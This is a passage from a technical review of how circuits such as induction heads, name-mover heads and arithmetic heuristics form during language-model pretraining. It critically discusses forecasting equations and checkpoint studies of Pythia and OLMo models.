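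*What needs to go right for an induction head?* clamps activations during training rather than weights, because a trained first layer helped a new network much more if both had started from the same random weights. Networks store the same information in different parts of the residual stream, so a layer taken from one network may not fit another. Clamping activations to a simple ideal pattern largely avoids this problem. More importantly, the clamped runs helped to explain training without clamps, since changes to the data that slowed matching or copying in isolation generally delayed the whole circuit too. We should expect this if normal training involves the same parts, although a harder task might also delay learning under other accounts.

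The objection applies less to the weight swaps between checkpoints, because both layers came from the same normal run and the researchers did not train the combined network further. Şahin and colleagues addressed the objection by examining the internals of their altered model. They found that function-vector heads, which help models infer a task from examples, still formed and still mattered for the answers. So the model kept at least one mechanism that ordinary models use for these tasks, though it may have acquired others that the researchers did not examine.

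## Forecasts of when a circuit or skill will appear

A researcher making a forecast predicts a number or an order of events in advance, then checks the prediction against a training run without intervening in it. The forecast must be tested on a new run, because an equation with adjustable constants will usually fit the runs used to set those constants. A close fit to those runs is therefore much weaker evidence than success on later ones.

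### An equation for induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of passages a model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in a passage. For every model they tracked how strongly its best head attended to the right token in repeated random sequences. They took the emergence point to be the moment when this score left its initial plateau and began to climb. The number of updates before that moment roughly follows

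U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000, 16^0.37 is 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is 73.5. Induction heads should therefore begin to form after 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so 2,800 updates cover about 46 million tokens.

The constants come from a fit to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at r = .986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy. Both numbers are a count of updates multiplied by B × C, which varied about 4,000-fold across the models, so they would correlate strongly even if the equation predicted updates rather poorly.

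Cross-validation is a stricter test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation's constants to 28 models, predicted the updates for the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out. The equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models. However, all 35 models came from one collection, and nobody had made forecasts before training them.

The researchers also trained six of the configurations with two more random seeds each. They appear to report the averages as base-10 logarithms. Converted back, the averages compare with the equation as follows:

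| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the equation | Updates observed (three seeds) | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

Results varied little between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the larger errors. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the seeds typically differed by about 2%, yet the equation's estimate is more than a third too low. According to the equation, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should have reduced the number of updates by 35%, but it reduced them by only 11%. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 should have reduced them by 40%, but the actual reduction was 16%. The benefit of larger batches and contexts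 seems to run out, which an equation of this form cannot express. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the equation to these six configurations alone, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47.

The equation has no term for model size because adding one did not improve it. The estimated exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. This interval is consistent with a model ten times larger forming induction heads about a quarter sooner or a third later. The data therefore rule out a large effect of size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but a moderate effect remains possible.

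### Fewer updates but more tokens

In the first four rows of the table, the batch size stays the same while the context grows from 64 to 2,048 tokens. At the longest context, induction heads appear after about one-seventh as many updates but more than four times as many tokens as at the shortest. According to the equation, each doubling of the context multiplies the updates by 0.65 and the tokens by 1.30. A comparison between two studies can therefore go wrong if time is measured in updates in one and in tokens in the other.

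Even when training time is measured in updates, the equation seems to contradict the theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, in which longer contexts make the circuit form later. In that theory, every update uses the exact average gradient, so a longer context only makes the right item harder to find. In ordinary training, a longer context also gives the model more tokens to learn from per update and more repeated pairs.

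Aoyama and colleagues think that these two benefits outweighed the greater difficulty of retrieval in most of their runs. Once the benefits run out, that difficulty may delay the heads' appearance. A few of their runs with very long contexts show signs of such a reversal, though they do not consider it established. The equation and the theory can therefore both be right. Testing the theory on text would require lengthening the context while keeping the tokens per update and the amount of repetition constant.

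The exponents give a little evidence that context has an effect of its own. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, B and C would have the same exponent. In the main fit, the exponents are 0.37 and 0.62, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. But in the fit to six configurations they are closer, at 0.47 and 0.59.

The equation's success mostly shows that training follows regular patterns. It does not require induction heads to work in a particular way. Any circuit that needs a certain amount of clear gradient signal might follow a similar equation, and Aoyama and Wilcox had already found that batch size has a similar effect on syntactic attention.

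### How reliable repetition has to be

The same researchers' experiments on repetition are more informative about the mechanism. The researchers distinguish the frequency of repetition, which is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, from its reliability, which is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "red fox saw the old dog red fox old dog", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before ("red" by "fox" and "old" by "dog"), so the reliability is 0.5.

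Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. The text otherwise followed the word-pair statistics of English. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that the researchers describe as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 0.9, a reliability of about 0.16 is enough. At a frequency of 0.01, it has to be about 0.89.

The most telling comparison is between two texts in which 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were reversed. The amount of repetition alone cannot explain this difference. The difference makes sense if the head works by copying, because in the second text copying what followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

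Natural text gave a compatible result. Induction heads did not form when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter and so rarely contained one. When repeated pairs were common enough for the heads to form, more repetition made the heads stronger but had no clear effect on when they appeared.

In some highly repetitive synthetic languages, heads raised the probability of the right token even though none attended strongly to the expected position. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these heads may copy by another mechanism. The boundary can therefore be used to predict when copying is useful, but it may not identify which circuit does the copying.

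### Forecasts for individual runs

The equation gives the same forecast for two runs that differ only in their random seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the difference between such runs using the previous-token head as an early sign. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, changing only the seed, and each model learned to copy somewhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

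The previous-token head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps before the runs learned to copy. The runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation .977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, so the ranking alone does not show that the circuit is a better predictor. But the loss gave only 50 steps of warning, because copying was already under way when it crossed its threshold.

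Howe then publicly recorded a rule, before training the test runs, that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right for all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a new language. These were true forecasts, though for tiny models on artificial text.

Forecasts based on a fixed delay failed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Forecasts based on a proportion worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to copying, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies copying at around step 5,950. The proportional forecast passed a blind test on five runs at another learning rate, but the margin for error was generous. For an alarm at step 5,000,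 copying at any step from 5,550 to 6,800 would have counted as correct.

These results also raise a problem for the equation of Aoyama and colleagues, which has no term for the learning rate. If the proportionality holds, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time to emergence. Halving the batch size should have much the same effect, but the equation's exponent of 0.37 implies an increase of only 29%. The two studies used very different text, so their constants need not match, but the fitted numbers seem unlikely to apply to training recipes in general.

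Howe's best evidence about the mechanism comes from runs in which copying could not develop. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs where the text contained no repetition or the model had only one layer. Howe had registered a prediction that the previous-token head would form even without repetition, but it did not. Each token in that text depended only on the one before it, so looking further back did not help the model predict the next token.

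Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without copying. The previous-token head now formed in all ten runs where copying was impossible, and every one of those runs produced a false alarm. A second rule, which also required the first signs of copying behaviour, produced no false alarms in either kind of language. This fits the account of the induction circuit, in which the previous-token head cannot copy by itself.

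In all 30 runs of the main experiment, the previous-token head appeared before copying. The second layer's weights for matching may still have partly formed before that head, as the mathematical analyses predict. Neither copying nor the usual induction score would have shown this, because neither can rise until both the head and the matching work. Howe's forecasts therefore support the list of parts but do not establish the order in which they form.

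Larger models trained on ordinary text seem harder to forecast. The Pythia models all used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens. For those settings, the equation predicts that induction heads will form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. In the three sizes Howe examined, they were absent at 1.07 billion tokens and present at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion.

The timing of a particular skill varies much more. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes on a prompt with a repeated pattern. The skill appeared at very different times in different runs. All 20 models with 160 or 410 million parameters acquired it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, although the equation gives the same time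 for all 50 runs.

The two findings are compatible if an induction head can start to form well before a model can complete every pattern that uses one. Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint just before the skill appeared and gave it the attention patterns of 16 heads from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. The result is somewhat less surprising because they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, but it still suggests that the skill depended on several attention patterns rather than on a single head.

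### The order in which models acquire skills

The order in which skills appear may be easier to predict than when each one will appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that language models follow an "implicit curriculum", acquiring skills in a similar order whatever their size or training text, and simple skills before combinations of them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or "b" into "B", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint with more than 80% accuracy.

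Models learned copying first, then simple changes to letters and word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other difficult tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged .81 and ranged from .64 to .93. Nobody registered a predicted order before testing a new model, but each pair is a fair test of a similar kind because the order in one model had no influence on the order in the other. The agreement depends on the scoring, falling to about .5 if the threshold is a share of each model's own best score.

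The evidence that components come before composites is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three cases before both. The 54 cases include ties, which must have been fairly common because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart.

All three composites that appeared before both of their components involve taking the first letter of something. The task design may explain this. The simple first-letter task shows the model a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites start from a single word, so they may not contain the component that the researchers tested. This does not explain most of the 19 milder exceptions. Some of those may be tasks that a model can learn directly. For example, a model might produce "RUNNING", an ordinary word in capitals, without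 first forming "running" and then converting it to capitals.

Even if every composite skill appeared after its components, that would be poor evidence that models chain the component skills. Composites are also rarer in ordinary text, so a model that learned each one separately would tend to learn them late too. The exceptions to this order are more informative, because a composite that really appears before one of its components cannot depend on that component. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not what happens inside the model.

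They also calculated a function vector for each task by averaging the activations at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. For each of 26 composite tasks, they then estimated accuracy at every checkpoint from the accuracies of the other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. The average R² was between .68 and .84, depending on the model. The estimated curve for translating French into uppercase English was almost exactly right (R² = .99), but the estimate for the opposite direction of translation was much less accurate (.51).

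This is a reconstruction, not a forecast of a new run. The method needs the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoint, and it can calculate the missing task's vector only if the model already answers some of that task's prompts correctly. R² here measures whether the two curves have the same shape, not whether they are at the same height. When Liu and colleagues made the estimates from simple tasks only, the average error in accuracy rose by 0.135, although R² changed much less. Two tasks could have similar vectors because they share a circuit, or because of something as basic as an answer in capital letters.

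School curricula teach mathematical skills in an order that was chosen without reference to language models. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) introduces MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems covering 44 skills from the American Common Core curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. Models learned these skills in an order that correlated with the order in which schools teach them, even though the training text was in random order.

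In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best skill after 28,000 updates was adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 updates, the model did about as well on first-grade word problems with numbers up to 20. However, only seven of the 44 skills reached 30% accuracy by the end of training. One of those seven was calculating squares and cubes, a sixth-grade skill that the school curriculum places after many others, and it began to improve about halfway through training.

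We can rule out the order of the training text as the cause of the correlation, but not how often each kind of problem appears in it. Small sums are common in ordinary writing. They also take fewer steps, so they are easier by almost any method of calculation. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method the models use.

### When a model switches from generalizing to memorizing

Researchers can also forecast which strategy a model will use. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this without examining the model's weights. In one of the paper's tasks, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model must predict the colour of the next ball. With a memorizing strategy, the model stores the contents of all D urns and works out which one the balls come from. With a generalizing strategy, it estimates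 the urn's contents from the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns.

Memorizing gives the lower loss on the training urns but requires more storage. Wurgaft and colleagues express the balance between the strategies as

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the extra loss of the generalizing strategy on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing strategies, which the researchers estimate from the compressed size of a program for each. The model's prediction is a mixture in which memorizing has a weight of 1/(1 + e^−η). At η = 0 the strategies count equally, and at η = 2 memorizing has a weight of 0.88.

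The first term grows during training while the second stays fixed, so a model can begin by generalizing and later switch to memorizing. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the switch happen four times as late. Adding urns makes memorizing more complex and can also reduce its advantage in loss. Both changes delay the switch.

For each type of task, the researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then closely matched the models' outputs for other training times and other values of D. On a linear regression task, it explained 97% of the variance on average.

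The researchers also derived riskier predictions. Their formula implies that even a model trained on very many tasks drifts slowly toward memorizing, and they observed this drift, contrary to an earlier study's claim that such a model only moves closer to generalizing. The formula also implies that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. Measurements confirmed this over most of the range, but in the last two cases the switch departed from the prediction as the move toward memorizing slowed. The researchers chose a schedule of falling learning rates for this experiment because it made training follow the theory more closely, so the prediction may be less accurate under other schedules.

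The formula also explains why models with wider MLPs memorize more, but Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit a new β for each width, so this is not a forecast. Their study was also limited to tasks in which only two strategies matter.

Their success supports the idea of a trade-off between loss and complexity, but many circuits could carry out either strategy. The formula also implies that the switch never happens if ΔL is zero. Singh and colleagues' account, in which the two strategies share a layer, implies the same thing, so their experiment with identical drawings fits both explanations. They found the shared layer by swapping weights between checkpoints, and no forecast of the model's outputs could have revealed it.

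## What saved checkpoints of larger models show

Forecasting and clamping require new training runs, which few researchers can afford for models with billions of parameters. Other researchers can still study how such a model developed if its makers publish checkpoints. These models learned from ordinary text, so the results are better evidence about normal training than experiments on invented facts are. However, researchers with only checkpoints cannot change the data or repeat the run with one part blocked.

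Most of the studies examine components of reasoning: choosing between two names, recalling a single fact, calculating with two numbers or inferring a task from examples. None of them tracks a circuit for chaining two facts, or a written chain of thought, through the main phase of training.

### What Pythia and OLMo make available

The Pythia models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same text. Each main model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. In the sizes that Howe examined, induction heads appear between steps 512 and 1,000, so the checkpoints can't show the order in which the parts of the circuit formed.

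OLMo is a more recent family with much longer training runs. One 7-billion-parameter version has a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens for the first 675 billion. In another widely used series, the first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to see induction heads form. The first checkpoint of OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, comes after 20 billion tokens. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that several induction heads had already formed by then.

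Researchers often examine only some of the available checkpoints, which adds to the uncertainty about how suddenly a change happened. Xu used about ten for each model. In OLMo, the share of attention heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text rose from 7% at one of these checkpoints to 70% at the next. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the two checkpoints are 147 billion training tokens apart, so the change could have been fairly gradual.

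### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple tasks through Pythia's training:

- In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- In the greater-than task, it should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
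- In subject–verb agreement, it should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is".
- In the pronoun task, it should refer to someone called Paul as "he".

They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion. For each task and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations outside it with those from a misleading prompt.

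Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning, and the two largest models learned to identify the indirect object more slowly than the medium-sized ones. The attention heads involved also formed at similar times across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form limits how fast even a large model can learn the task, but they did not intervene in training to test this.

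The heads' roles shifted during training, but performance hardly changed. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and stopped suddenly at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function while another head acquired it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out how the finished model identifies the indirect object. Induction heads and, in most sizes, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. A second group of heads uses this to direct the name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John". For each step, the researchers used patching to measure how much of the total effect came from the expected kind of head. This share was generally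 above 50% (above 70% for the final step) and stayed fairly stable through the rest of training.

The algorithm therefore seems to stay the same even when the individual heads change, at least at this level of description. Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so they counted the algorithm as unchanged if a different head took over the same role. They tested stability for only one of the four tasks, and only at checkpoints where every kind of head was already present. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the model had solved the task differently before then.

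### What becomes of old induction heads

Xu found similar turnover in the induction circuits of three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other position. Of the heads that met this standard either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third met it at both times. In OLMo, heads joined the circuit but none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads' attention to the correct token fell from more than 150 times the average to three times or less.

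A head that loses the induction pattern may still help with copying. Xu tested this by ablating such heads and measuring how often the models completed a pattern in random text. In Pythia, the three heads that lost the induction pattern had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first appeared but had almost no effect at the end of training.

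One of OLMoE's former induction heads had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing it from the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only about 4–5%. This is surprising because the standard induction circuit has no duplicate-token head. Xu regards finding the earlier occurrence as one step of the computation. A later head might then attend to the token after that occurrence, which would produce the same result in a different way.

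Xu's estimates of when the circuits form are less reliable. In the main analysis, Pythia's induction circuit first appears at 6.3 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint Xu sampled was at 1.1 billion, so the circuit could have formed at any point between them. A separate measurement in the same paper found a strong induction head at 2.1 billion. Xu also studied only one training run of each model, so what happens to particular heads may differ in other runs.

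Some induction heads appear to take on a more advanced role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To identify function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much it helped the model answer correctly.

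In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head, but we should expect this to be rarer anyway because function-vector heads form much later.

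They also ablated heads in 12 finished models, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed the ability to learn a task from ten examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads harmed it much more. The induction heads mattered more for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss later in a text. So the two measures of in-context learning depend on different heads.

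Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Alternatively, the heads that seem to switch may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall because they now do several things. They consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads without strong induction behaviour also hurts performance. But their conjecture does not explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

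The conjecture also requires evidence that function-vector heads develop less well without induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this. Şahin and colleagues trained a model without a reward for copying, and it formed function-vector heads even though it had only one strong induction head. Function-vector heads therefore seem able to form without a full set of induction heads, although that one head may have been needed. Neither study tested tasks that require several dependent steps.

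### A circuit that gets worse before it gets better

Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the indirect-object algorithm only after its parts had formed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the same task earlier in training. Pythia models begin by choosing between the two names at random, then get worse than chance before improving. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000, even as its loss on ordinary text kept falling. The dip also occurred in nine further runs with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights, and it persisted when the researchers changed the names and sentences.

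They measured the preference as the model's output score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged −0.75 at step 2,000, which makes "John" about twice as probable as "Mary". By the end of training it was +3.79, or odds of about 44 to 1 in favour of "Mary".

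Dahiya and Blondin propose that the model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to suppress it. They first looked for the position in the prompt where the relevant information changes its effect. In several layers, they replaced the activation at one position with a random vector of the same length. The score difference changed as follows:

| Position disrupted | Change at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
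|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The token after the first "John" | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the effect at the second "John" changes direction. At step 2,000, the model does better without the information at that position, but the finished model depends on it. Patching in an activation from a prompt with "Alice" in the same position had almost the same effect as the random vector. The change therefore comes from removing the original information, not from adding another name. This experiment does not show what the information is or which heads use it.

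The researchers then looked for heads that promoted the wrong name. In the smallest model, they selected the 21 of 144 heads whose replacement improved the answer on one set of prompts. They tested these heads on new names and sentences by replacing each head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over prompts without repeated names. Because the average covers many names, it does not introduce a particular competitor to "John". The score difference rose by 0.80, about as much as the model's original preference for the wrong name.

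This shows that the selected heads do harm, but not that they copy. The researchers next replaced only what these heads read at the first "John" with the information for "Mary". The heads then promoted "Mary", as they should if they copy whatever name is there. This is the strongest evidence for copying, because a head that favoured "John" for some other reason would not have switched names.

Finally, Dahiya and Blondin found the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model and traced it back through training. In the smallest model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85% a thousand steps later, when the model's choices began to improve. The researchers then inserted the head's final weights into the model from the low point:

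| | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Improvement when copying heads' outputs are averaged | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Suppressing head's attention to second name, at the low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same, at the end of training | 93% | 34% | 53% |
| Score difference at the low point with the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |

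With this one head transplanted, all three models preferred the correct name on average. The immature models must therefore have contained much of the information that the head needs. The transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap in score difference between the immature and finished models, so other parts must also have improved during training. Removing the head from the finished models reduced their preference for the correct name, but they still chose it in 78% to 99% of cases.

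Together, these interventions support the proposed imbalance between copying and suppression, but they do not explain why copying develops first. Suppressing a name may lower the loss only once copying has made that name a strong candidate, or the order may depend on the training text. Dahiya and Blondin suggest delaying copying during training to see whether suppression also develops later.

The information at the second name also changes from harmful to useful in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. In OLMo, disrupting that information improved the score difference by only 0.04 early in training but reduced it by 5.1 at the end. The researchers did not establish that these models use the same copying and suppressing heads.

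*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in the newer OLMo-2 family, on a task where models should copy a label only if it occurs repeatedly in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model could copy repeated labels at the first checkpoint tested (21 billion tokens). It learned later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, not to copy labels that occurred only once. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both abilities were largely present at the first checkpoint tested, so their order is unknown.

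Choosing the right name requires several dependent steps inside the model, but it doesn't require combining facts. The study is still relevant to multi-step reasoning because it shows that a model can fail while part of the necessary circuit already works, and that the working part can cause the wrong answer.

### Does an algorithm replace arithmetic heuristics?

Small networks trained only on modular addition can move from memorizing answers to using a general algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether something similar happens in language models. They studied single calculations, such as "226 − 68 =", in four models and traced how the mechanism for solving them developed in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

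"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" found that the finished models do arithmetic with many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". A few attention heads move information about the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the middle and later MLPs then respond to patterns in the calculation. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two together would give 158, 168 and 178 the largest boost, and further rules could single out 158.

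To test this account, the researchers ablated the neurons for the rules that applied to each calculation. Accuracy fell much more than when they ablated the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. This is better evidence than recognizable activation patterns alone, because the account predicted which calculations would fail.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined Pythia every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which they found good performance, to the end of training. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. On average, the neurons that already had their final function at a given checkpoint accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. The rest came from other heuristics that later lost their importance.

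Ablating 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint examined. If a separate algorithm had produced the correct answers at first while the heuristics developed alongside it, ablation should have done little damage at the early checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that heuristics were the main mechanism throughout this period, with no sign of an algorithm that preceded or replaced them.

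The first checkpoint Nikankin and colleagues examined comes after about 48 billion training tokens, so a different mechanism could have produced the few correct answers before then. The distinction between an algorithm and a set of heuristics also depends on the level of description. Other researchers had found wave-like number representations in language models fine-tuned on addition, and Nikankin and colleagues see these as part of a larger mechanism. The models they studied also represent a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to use the digit-by-digit method taught in schools.

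Of the checkpoint studies described here, this one comes closest to multi-step reasoning, but each prompt contains only one operation and the model answers immediately. The results therefore do not show how a model carries an intermediate result through a longer calculation, or what it does when it can write out its steps.

### Recall of single facts

A model that answers a two-hop question by chaining facts must be able to recall single facts. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues studied this ability in OLMo-7B in *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), using 160 facts, such as Canada's capital or the director of *The Godfather*. They used 39 checkpoints from between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, and the final model, which was trained on 2.7 trillion.

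The model learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. It first reached 80% accuracy after about 104 billion tokens when the answer was a location, country, language or sport, and after 293 billion when the answer was a person's name. Hakimi and colleagues think names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than places.

Ablation would have taken too much computation at this scale, so they used a method that starts from the output and traces back the connections that contribute most to it. They then classified the attention heads by the tokens they helped process. At the first checkpoint, 113 of the 1,024 heads were active, most of them throughout the sentence. By the end, 423 were active, including many that contributed only to the answers for a particular relation or fact. The MLPs seemed more stable, but each contains thousands of neurons,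 which could change their functions without affecting this measure.

Heads specific to one answer changed roles most often. Only 48% kept their role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 95% of general-purpose heads. Some of this turnover may be noise, because a head's role depends on a fixed threshold and an answer may be only a few tokens long. The final model also shared few answer-specific heads with the last intermediate checkpoint, but more than two-thirds of training took place between the two.

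These results show which parts of the model contribute to an answer as it learns, but not which parts are necessary for that answer. They also don't show whether the model stores a fact twice, as it would have to if it answered two-hop questions with the circuit found in small models. Testing this would require asking questions that use the same fact in the first hop and in the second, then tracing each lookup through training.

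### Following features with crosscoders

The studies above start from a task and look for the heads or neurons that perform it. A crosscoder starts from the model's activations and finds recurring features in them, such as a direction that becomes active on plural nouns. Sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool, do this for one checkpoint at a time. They produce a separate list of features for each checkpoint, and it is hard to tell which features on two lists correspond.

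A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, gave the same text to three checkpoints of a model and recorded the activation x_c from the middle layer of each checkpoint c. The crosscoder combines these into a shared set of feature strengths f, and then uses f to reconstruct each activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)
x̂_c = D_c f + d_c.

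ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices E_c and D_c are different for each checkpoint, but the features are the same. The crosscoder learns by minimizing

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖.

The first term penalizes the crosscoder for inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes it for using many features at once. D_c,i is the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction for checkpoint c. If this vector is close to zero for an early checkpoint and long for a later one, the feature probably emerged between them.

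A feature can be present without affecting the answer. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These are three of the features they found in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters:

| The feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
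|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The researchers conclude that more general grammatical features gradually replace those tied to particular tokens. The percentages show when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered. A feature that had a very small effect at one checkpoint and none at the others would still score 100% at that checkpoint.

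Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders to track features through training. Most features began to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones emerged later. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a statistical learning phase to a feature learning phase, and they link feature development to task performance.

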